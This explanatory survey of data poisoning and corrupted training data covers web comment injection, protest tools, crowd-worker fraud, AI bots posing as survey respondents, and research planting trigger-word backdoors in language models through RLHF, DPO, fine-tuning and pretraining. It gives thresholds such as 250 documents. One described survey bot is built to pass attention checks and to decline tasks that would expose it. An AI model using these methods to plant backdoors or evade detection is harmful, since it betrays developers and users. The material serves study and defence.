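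Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it is missing from every large dataset of the past decade because websites often resize or re-encode their images, which changes the hash even when nobody has tampered with them. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A strict hash check would have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, to guard against an attack that nobody had detected. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

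A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could alter a malicious image until it matched. Even a strict hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer saw it, so an image that someone had tampered with earlier would still pass the check.

Wikipedia's snapshots need a different remedy, because its articles are supposed to change. One proposal is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker who does not know when an article will be copied would then have to keep a bad edit in place all day to be sure it is included. Volunteers take an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, so this would protect an estimated 1 − 2.5/24 of the articles, or about 90%.

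The other proposal is to delay each snapshot by a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. In the editing history, volunteers made about 50% of their corrections within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would reduce the share of vandalism left uncorrected from about 50% to 10%. Neither proposal helps with a false statement that no editor notices, and both are less effective for articles and languages that few people watch. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

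Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted original for comparison and no editors to correct its pages. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could accept an image and caption only if they appear together on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. This defence is weaker if an outsider can add material to thousands of sites without controlling any of them.

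### Comments that reach the training set

Graf and colleagues investigated that possibility using comment sections. They imagined an attacker who runs a program that posts comments on many websites, much as propagandists use automated accounts on social media. The comments are meant for web crawlers to collect rather than for people to read. The attacker does not know which pages a developer will collect.

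The HALFLIFE method estimates the probability that text planted on a page ends up in a training set. It multiplies the probabilities that the page accepts outside text, that the text survives collection and extraction, and that the page passes the filters.

To estimate the first probability, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a 2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total, then ran an extraction program, which kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases. They then applied the filters from the Dolma 3 process. The rule-based filter passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three. Deduplication made no difference.

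The overall estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The calculation for a million crawled pages follows.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
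| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Most of the loss after extraction has little to do with the comment's content. The filters assess whole documents, so a short comment usually passes or fails with the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. The researchers also had a language model repeatedly rewrite planted comments based on earlier results, but this did not significantly improve survival.

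An attacker has a 0.13% chance of success on a randomly chosen page, so corrupting 0.13% of the archive's pages would require commenting on every page that has comments. Graf and colleagues point out that this share is larger than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. A smaller campaign might be enough, since they cite an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025) in which 250 documents planted a backdoor in a language model. At a 0.13% success rate, getting 250 documents into the training set would mean targeting about 190,000 random pages, of which roughly 6,000 would have comments.

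The figure for pages where a stranger can post is probably lower than 3.4%. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, the researchers found that only 84,429 (23%) let people comment without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the overall estimate would fall to about 0.03%, below Wikipedia's share. Some sites also block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a saved page.

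The researchers simulated all of these insertions. They posted comments through real blogging software, but only on copies they ran themselves, to avoid harming other people's sites. They tested only one public set of filters, and a company's private crawler and filters may let through more or less. In their training experiments, such text shifted the preferences of small models, though later training removed much of the effect.

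Advertisements, like comments, let strangers place material on other people's pages, often without the owner's approval. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages saved by Common Crawl and found that 92.9% were empty and none contained a text advertisement. Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, and scripts load most advertisements. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, most of the advertisements appeared, but three quarters were in separate frames whose contents a crawler doesn't read as part of the page. A few slots contained readable text, but advertisers had not written any of it.

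Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of tampering more than others. Graf and colleagues planted each kind of tampered text in about 300 documents and had a language model paraphrase them. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Answers made of random characters, which an attacker might use to make a model produce nonsense, survived in only 1.2%. A meaningless trigger word for a backdoor survived in 6.7%. Because paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, it leaves most ordinary false claims in place but removes much of what a backdoor needs.

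The researchers suggest that developers remove comments or filter them more strictly than the main text. Developers could also compare successive copies of a page and check new comments more closely. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people post, and remove repetitive comments. Smaller languages may need these measures most, because an attacker needs fewer comments to make up a noticeable share of the text in those languages.

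### Protest and propaganda

Some website owners publish misleading data to defend their sites against crawlers. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes a site owner called Aaron, who noticed that Facebook's crawler had made over 30 million requests to his site. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so he wrote a program called Nepenthes to give it some force. Nepenthes leads crawlers into an endless maze of pages and can feed them babble, meaningless text that imitates the word patterns of real writing. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, offers a similar trap called AI Labyrinth. According to Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian article on these tools, large publishers have begun to use AI Labyrinth.

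Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to alter an image slightly before posting it. The image looks almost the same to a person, but a model trained on it may learn the wrong thing. Rambler notes that the changes stay with an image when other people copy it, whereas a trap protects only what remains on the site.

Poison Fountain, a project with a broader aim, began in January 2026. It asks website owners to link to pages of incorrect material so that crawlers will collect them, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026). 24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, a Croatian report, says that the material looks normal but contains faults, such as errors in computer code. One of the anonymous organisers told The Register, a technology news site, that he or she worked for a large American technology company involved in AI. The organisers argue that regulation is too slow and that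 the technology has already spread, so the training data are the best remaining target.

There is less evidence about propagandists. Graf and colleagues' paper has *computational propaganda* in its title, but it uses propaganda as a model for how an attack might work and doesn't document a real one. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, a blog post, suggests that a site with China-friendly articles about Taiwan and Africa may be aimed at language models. The site also publishes stories about journalism, which the blogger suspects are meant to attract links from journalists and so make the site look trustworthy. The blogger had linked to it too. The blogger offers no proof of who runs the site or why, and says the theory may be wrong.

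The protesters argue that AI companies take creative work without permission and burden other people's websites, and that requests to stop have not worked. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026), a Polish blog post, starts from an article that asks whether data poisoning is a new form of civil disobedience. Wilkowski agrees that people can often manipulate these systems, but he finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online.

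Others object that the harm falls on people outside the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* considers the artists' frustration justified, but warns that hospitals, banks and government agencies often use models with narrower datasets and fewer checks. A medical system might give good advice about every condition except one. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models whose training data included a little medical misinformation made more harmful errors but scored normally on standard medical tests. 24sata adds that everyone who relies on search and automatic summaries could be harmed.

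This objection is stronger against some methods than others. A trap on a private website mainly wastes the resources of a company whose crawler ignored the owner's instructions. False statements on a public forum can also mislead human readers, even if no model trains on them. Faulty code is worse still, because the plan, if it works, harms the people who run the code.

### Search results and training data

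Some apparent successes of data poisoning may not have involved training. Many chatbots and search engines look up current web pages when someone asks a question, then have a model summarise them. A false page can influence the answer as soon as the search finds it, without changing the model.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results included a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, traces the claim partly to a Reddit group that invents stories for AI systems to repeat, and partly to the search system mixing up its sources. One of the group's stories was that J.D. Vance had died of rabies. The group has 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The incident shows that invented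 stories can reach search answers, but it is not evidence that any of those companies trained on them.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search rather than training, because a day is too short for a company to collect the page, train a large model on it and release the result.

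Showing that planted material has entered a training set is much harder. According to Rambler, OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, but filters can remove a page after a crawler collects it. Rambler and TechRadar stress that companies clean their data before training. Nonsense text from a trap may be easier to remove than a fluent false claim, though Graf and colleagues did not test this. Futurism says only that Poison Fountain could in theory cause serious trouble on a large enough scale.

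Outsiders can search for a planted claim in an open training set such as Dolma 3, but not in a company's private data. If a model repeats the claim with web search switched off, that suggests it learned the claim in training, especially if the claim appears only on the planted pages. To show that those pages were the cause, the developer would need to find them in the training set and compare the model with one trained without them.

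## How do annotators, raters and survey respondents corrupt data?

People who plant comments for crawlers to collect must get them past extraction and filters. People a developer pays for data face fewer obstacles, because the developer wants their answers. Annotators label records, for example by naming the object in a photograph. Raters compare or score things, such as two chatbot answers. Survey respondents report their own behaviour and opinions.

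### Paying for answers

On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, a buyer posts a task and registered workers complete it for a fixed fee. Prolific and CloudResearch run their own panels of workers and check who joins, while other companies resell access to respondents from several panels. Because the fee is fixed, a worker who hurries earns more per hour. Buyers try to guard against hurried work by mixing in questions with known answers, giving the same item to several workers, and hiring only people whose earlier work other buyers approved.

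Psychologists disagree about where bad answers come from. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper that attributed more than 97% of its MTurk responses to bots. Justin Sulik replied that the researchers had skipped the usual quality checks, counted unfinished questionnaires and paid too little for a long, dull survey. He expects 5% to 10% of the data to be junk, depending on the platform, mostly because people are careless.

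Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, investigated MTurk accounts with a history of poor data. His team showed the account holders pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant, which is called brinjal in India. The Indian name was given by 96% of the account holders, and video interviews confirmed that they were people rather than bots. Litman also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker accounts.

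These respondents said yes more often than no, perhaps because a yes can qualify someone for more paid studies. This matters most in surveys about rare behaviour. If 4% of respondents say yes to everything, the results will show 4% of people doing something even if nobody does it. In 2020, a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that some Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. Attempts to replicate it, including one by Litman, revealed serious problems with the data.

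Working conditions can push many honest people in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that what raters notice, tolerate and reward may shift with the conditions they work under, and that raters who share those conditions may make correlated errors. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then n raters reduce the error of an average only as much as

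n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters would. With a ρ of 0.1, a hundred raters are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than ten. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. It argues that ratings often express no real preference at all, in which case there is no true value for an average to approach.

### Four annotators with the same accuracy

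Suppose four annotators each decide whether photographs contain a dog. Half of the photographs do. A fifth of all the photographs show snow, and half of those contain a dog. Each annotator is right 80% of the time.

| Annotator | Says "dog" when there is one | Says "dog" when there is none | Where the errors fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, guesses on 40% of photographs | 80% | 20% | At random |
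| Biased, says "dog" when unsure | 100% | 40% | Only on photographs without a dog |
| Dishonest, copies a model's answers | 80% | 20% | Wherever the model is wrong |
| Hostile, reverses every label for snow | 80% | 20% | Only on photographs with snow |

A developer who checks only accuracy would rate the four annotators equally. The careless annotator's errors have no pattern, so more data can make up for them. The biased annotator labels 70% of the photographs "dog" instead of 50%. The dishonest annotator's errors recur in the work of everyone who copies the same model. If the hostile annotator supplies most of the labels for snow photographs, a model can learn the reversed rule for them, as it could from the clinic that swapped 0 and 1. Reversed labels do not prove a motive, since the clinic could have made an honest mistake.

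### When a majority vote fails

The usual remedy for unreliable annotators is to ask several and take the majority label. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all five are right on 32.8% of items, exactly four on 41.0% and exactly three on 20.5%, so the majority is right on 94% of items.

Now suppose that three of the five copy their answers from the same model, which is also right 80% of the time. The three always agree, so they always form the majority, and the majority is right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single annotator. If only two copy, the majority's accuracy still falls to about 90%.

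Hiring more annotators helps only if few enough of them copy the model's answers. When there are two possible labels and the model gets an item wrong, only annotators who work independently can vote for the correct label. If they are right 80% of the time and a share c of all annotators copies, the correct label gets 0.8(1 − c) of the vote when the number of annotators is very large. This is a majority only when c is below 37.5%. Above that, the majority repeats all the model's mistakes.

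### Estimating each annotator's errors

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, although some are more accurate than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any correct answers. They had patient records in mind, where several observers may record the same fact differently.

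Their method gives each annotator an error table, which holds the probability of each answer for each possible true label. The first two columns of figures in the dog example are such a table. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a modern version of the method, describes two steps that the program repeats:

1. Use the current error tables to estimate how likely each label is for each item.
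2. Use those estimated labels to recalculate each annotator's error table.

The program can start from the majority labels. Annotators who often disagree with the majority get worse tables, so they have less influence in the next round. This changes some of the estimated labels, which then changes the tables again.

The final label can differ from the majority vote. Suppose that one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, and that sick and healthy patients are equally common. The first annotator labels a patient "sick" and the other two say "healthy". If the patient is sick, the probability of these answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.152. If the patient is healthy, it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.018. The probability that the patient is sick is therefore 0.152/(0.152 + 0.018), or 89%.

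Error tables also make a consistent bias informative. The biased annotator in the dog example never misses a dog, so that person's "no dog" labels are always correct, while their "dog" labels are only weak evidence. But each table averages over all the items an annotator labels, so the hostile annotator's table is identical to the careless one's and contains no information about snow.

The calculation multiplies the probabilities for different annotators, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label. Copying breaks this assumption. In the example with five annotators and two possible labels, the program starts from the majority labels, which are always the three copiers' labels, so it rates the copiers as 100% accurate. An honest annotator's label matches the copied label when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or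 68%, so the program rates the two honest annotators as 68% accurate. At the next step the copiers' labels completely override the others, and nothing changes after that. All five annotators are right 80% of the time, and so are the final labels, but the program reports those labels as certain.

### Errors in the test sets

Even datasets that researchers use to compare models contain labelling errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio. They used trained models to find items whose labels looked wrong, then had five MTurk workers review each of these items, or each item in a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. The workers could choose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three workers chose the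 original label alone, the researchers counted that label as an error.

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten datasets. The estimates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches. The paper reported 2,916 errors among the 50,000 images (5.8%) in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers commonly use for testing.

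These figures are minimums because nobody checked the labels that the models had not flagged. But some of the errors are really ambiguities. For 597 of the 2,916 ImageNet images, most workers thought that both labels applied, and for another 598, no answer won a majority. Northcutt and colleagues also found that corrections were occasionally wrong even when all five workers agreed on them.

The researchers concluded that most of the noise was systematic. A tiger, for example, was more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player. Larger models reproduced these errors more often than smaller ones, so they scored better against the original labels of the mislabelled images but worse against the corrected ones. The error rates found were too low for this to change the ranking of models on ImageNet, but the researchers calculated that if mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent,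 ResNet-18, a fairly small network, would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

### Answers written by language models

Some crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text.

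That range includes the 37.5% at which copying defeats a majority vote in the dog example, but the two cases are not directly comparable. Using a language model saves workers more effort on a summary than on a yes-or-no label, and workers who use different models may not make the same errors. Veselovsky and colleagues were unsure how far their result applied to other tasks.

Answers written by a language model are hard to recognise because they look like careful work. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* argues that researchers can therefore no longer rely on coherence as a sign of good data. Even when people only consult a model, their answers can take on its distortions, and extreme opinions may become rarer, for example.

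Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete whole surveys without a human worker. The program answers as a person with an invented age, education, income and party, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human mouse movements and typing errors. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which test whether a respondent is reading the questions. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that would have revealed unusual abilities, such as reciting the US Constitution.

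When Westwood added one instruction telling the program to favour the Republicans, it chose their candidate for 2028 in 97.3% of trials, up from 38.3%, and still reported the party it had been assigned. Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed the leader in each poll. So few would have been enough because the race was close. If one candidate leads by 16 people in a sample of 1,600, then 17 fake supporters of the other candidate reverse the result.

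In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood gave his program a survey to complete, whereas a real attacker's program would have to join a panel, build a credible history and avoid the panel's checks. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would need panel accounts and that the panel would have to select them. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so both have an interest in the reputation of online panels.

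*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms to estimate how many were automated. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on any other platform. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like the output of older scripted bots than of language models. The quality of human answers varied far more between platforms. Companies with their own panels provided the best answers, at the lowest cost per acceptable answer.

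According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built the detector. In a pilot, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But Westwood, who declined to take part, points out that outside researchers cannot test the detector. Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about Westwood's program, whose code he has not released.

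Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If people online also fail 2.4% of the time and the tests catch every AI program, a failure rate of 6% means that about 3.7% of respondents are programs. The true share would be lower if people fail more often at home, where they may work less carefully than under supervision.

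Both studies found the most suspected bots on MTurk and far fewer on Prolific. The Prolific-funded study used only participants with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the gap between its figures and the others. Both studies miss any bots that can pass their tests.

### Corrupted ratings for chat models

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach chat models which answers people prefer. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

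In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied what a dishonest rater could do. They took a public set of about 42,500 comparisons in which raters had picked the less harmful answer. In some of these, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and reversed the choice. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make a model give harmful answers when a prompt contained that word.

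Altering only 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 43%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same. Only altered prompts contained the trigger, so the data had no honest labels for such prompts to contradict the wrong ones.

| Share of comparisons altered | Reward model's accuracy without trigger | Reward model's accuracy with trigger | Backdoor in chat model |
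|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 73% | No |
| 1% | 75% | 42% | No |
| 4% | 74% | 30% | No |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | Yes |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | Yes |

The chat model was more resistant. During its training, it writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose or label them. In models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the backdoor appeared once the attacker altered 5% of the comparisons. Altering 3% was enough for a backdoor that worked mainly on one topic, murder.

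Rando and Tramèr suspect that poisoning 5% of the data would be impractical for a real attacker, and their set-up favoured the attacker in other ways. They assumed that the same person writes a prompt and ranks the answers, that nobody checks the rankings, and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages of training. The attack would be harder if a second person ranked the answers. However, they used an existing dataset, so they could not test an attacker who adapts prompts to the model.

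Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested DPO on 22 models. They altered 3% of the comparisons so that the preferred answer mentioned a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever the prompt ended with the trigger "What do you think?" They measured how much more often each model mentioned the subject in response to the trigger.

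Averaged over four subjects, the increase ranged from less than 1 percentage point to 82, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Llama 2 family, the increase was 12 points for the larger model and 67 for the smaller one. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for one nearly thirty times its size. This attacker was more powerful than Rando and Tramèr's because it could rewrite the answers as well as choose between them.

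*SAFER* (2025) cites two experiments with lower thresholds. In one, corrupting 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor through DPO. In the other, reversing a carefully chosen 0.3% of the labels manipulated a model. But a model can learn a corrupted preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) altered 10% of the comparisons and found that the resulting preference carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote. A single threshold is unlikely to hold for all such attacks, since the share needed depends on the model, the training method and the attacker's goal.

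Some developers also train models on votes from ordinary users, who do not have to pass a hiring check. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a user could get a model to produce a false statement some of the time, then approve it whenever it appeared. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on such votes repeated invented facts in other contexts. In the main experiments, the false votes made up a tenth of a small training set, a far larger share than one user could supply to a popular chatbot trained equally on everyone's votes.

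Raters can also steer a model without a trigger, by misreporting their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that standard preference training can behave like a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option's score depends on how many comparisons it wins. This gives a rater who wants one answer to come first a reason to vote against its closest rival, even when the rival is the better answer in a comparison.

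A minority of corrupted ratings can have a wider effect if a model trained on them takes over the labelling. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a small model on human ratings and used it to label comparisons for training a model about fourteen times larger. The researchers reversed between 5% and 20% of the human ratings to favour harmful answers. As that share grew, the small model preferred harmful answers more often and the large model became more harmful.

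## How much bad text does it take to change a language model?

A chat model is trained on human ratings late in its development, after pretraining. In pretraining, the model processes a huge collection of text and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The loss at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Nobody labels this text, so a planted document can change the model only by changing which tokens it treats as likely to follow which others.

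### Random text

Web crawls pick up gibberish from decoding errors and neglected websites. To measure its effect, Ru, Xie and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, on 8 billion tokens of web text mixed with random tokens (*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, 2025). They drew the random tokens from GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000, and made about 100 of them more frequent to imitate real gibberish. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the training data, and by about 1% when it made up 20%.

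The noise barely changed task scores. The researchers froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal features to sort texts by sentiment or topic. Average accuracy over four such tasks was 71.2% with no noise, 71.3% with 1%, 71.1% with 5% and 71.3% with 20%. On text from Wikipedia and from scientific papers, the models trained with noise had a slightly lower loss than the model trained without it.

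Average accuracy fell to 69.8% in one variant, where the researchers drew 5% noise from a narrow band of the vocabulary. The loss on clean text was nevertheless lower than with evenly spread noise, which shows that a lower loss doesn't always mean better results on tasks. The drop in accuracy disappeared with a slightly larger classifier, so it is weak evidence of harm.

Ru and colleagues explain the small effect by assuming that real text and random text never share a context. Gibberish is easy to recognize, so the model can learn that more gibberish follows it without changing its predictions for ordinary sentences. They compare this to a bilingual model, in which French text does little damage to English because the preceding words show which language comes next. The random tokens also offer very little to learn, and the model's loss on them fell only slowly throughout training.

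Random text can still harm a model by replacing useful text. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced whole training sequences with random tokens, so their models saw less clean text as the noise increased. They tested the models on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word the model has to predict, and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

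| Model size | Random sequences | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0% | 405 |
| 160 million parameters | 10% | 405 |
| 160 million parameters | 30% | 489 |
| 160 million parameters | 50% | 797 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0% | 114 |
| 1 billion parameters | 5% | 130 |
| 1 billion parameters | 10% | 142 |
| 1 billion parameters | 15% | 160 |

These effects are much larger than those in GPT-2, probably because the training runs were so short. The 1-billion-parameter model processed only about 1.6 billion tokens, and losing 15% of them hurt its performance. GPT-2 processed nearly 200 billion tokens and went through the same web text at least 20 times, so it had more clean text than it needed. When Ru and colleagues compared models that had processed equal amounts of clean text, the effect of noise shrank further.

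Enough noise can also make training fail outright. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on part of the training data for Meta's Llama 4, with random tokens inserted. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and counted the runs that diverged, meaning that the loss jumped and stayed high for at least 600 steps. No run on clean data diverged. With a 540-million-parameter model, no run diverged at 30% noise, but all 20 did at 70%.

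The kind of noise mattered as much as the amount. Training diverged more often when the random tokens came from a smaller set, and most often when the set had only five tokens. The choice of those five made almost no difference. Real noise often has a small vocabulary. For example, the long identification codes that fill some web pages consist of digits and a few letters. Deeper models also diverged more easily. One with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of its tokens were noise.

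These failures qualify the reassuring result from GPT-2, which came from a small model and mostly from noise with a large vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues prevented them by adding QK-layernorm, a step that rescales the numbers a network compares to select which earlier tokens to use. With it, no run diverged at any noise level. Divergence is also easier for a developer to notice than a backdoor, because it makes the loss jump, while a backdoor barely changes the loss on ordinary text.

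### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, also planted random text, but always after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters from a real document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

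They trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

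The researchers tested each model by giving it the openings of 300 unseen documents, with and without the trigger at the end, and comparing the perplexity of the text it generated. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

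| Model size | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 planted documents | Average gap between planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

If the attack had depended on the planted documents' share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed more than 5,000 for the largest. "Near-constant" is a loose description, though, because the researchers tried only three counts. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents at every size, so it could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without showing up in the final results. Some further support for a near-constant number comes from the training runs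 with 500 planted documents, where the backdoor appeared after about the same number of them in every model.

The comparison with GPT-2 shows that the amount of random text matters little by itself. At 20% noise, GPT-2's training set contained about 2 billion random tokens, yet the model's behaviour on ordinary text hardly changed. The 250 planted documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, including the real text at the start of each. A model can learn when to expect random tokens even though it can't learn to predict the tokens themselves. The gibberish in the planted documents always followed the trigger, so the model could learn that any token is about as likely as any other after that word. This made the position of the noise systematic, in the opening section's terms, even though each token was random.

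Souly and colleagues tried another behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed training from a published version saved halfway through, and planted text that switched from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, but the success rate depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had processed.

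However, the number 250 did not hold in other experiments. In one test, the researchers filled whole training batches with planted text, and the attack succeeded after four batches, or about 4,000 examples. It took that many partly because the examples were packed together. A network adjusts its weights once per batch, so examples in the same batch share an adjustment. In other tests too, the model needed more examples when they were packed more densely. An attacker who scatters documents over the web avoids this problem.

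The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of planted examples needed for a given success rate hardly changed when they raised the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They fitted a formula to the results and estimated that a success rate of 80% takes about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow.

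OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result when the researchers fine-tuned it to answer in German after a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a much larger effect than dataset size. The attack needed only 20 planted examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

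Producing gibberish and switching languages are easy behaviours to learn and measure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours, such as taking harmful actions only in certain situations, would need more documents. The largest model they pretrained had 13 billion parameters, so it is an extrapolation to assume that the number of documents needed stays roughly the same for the biggest commercial models.

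### Why the count can matter more than the share

Suppose that c clean passages contain some phrase and continue it in the usual way, while m planted passages contain the same phrase and continue it in the attacker's way. The loss is lowest when the model gives the attacker's continuation a probability of

m / (m + c).

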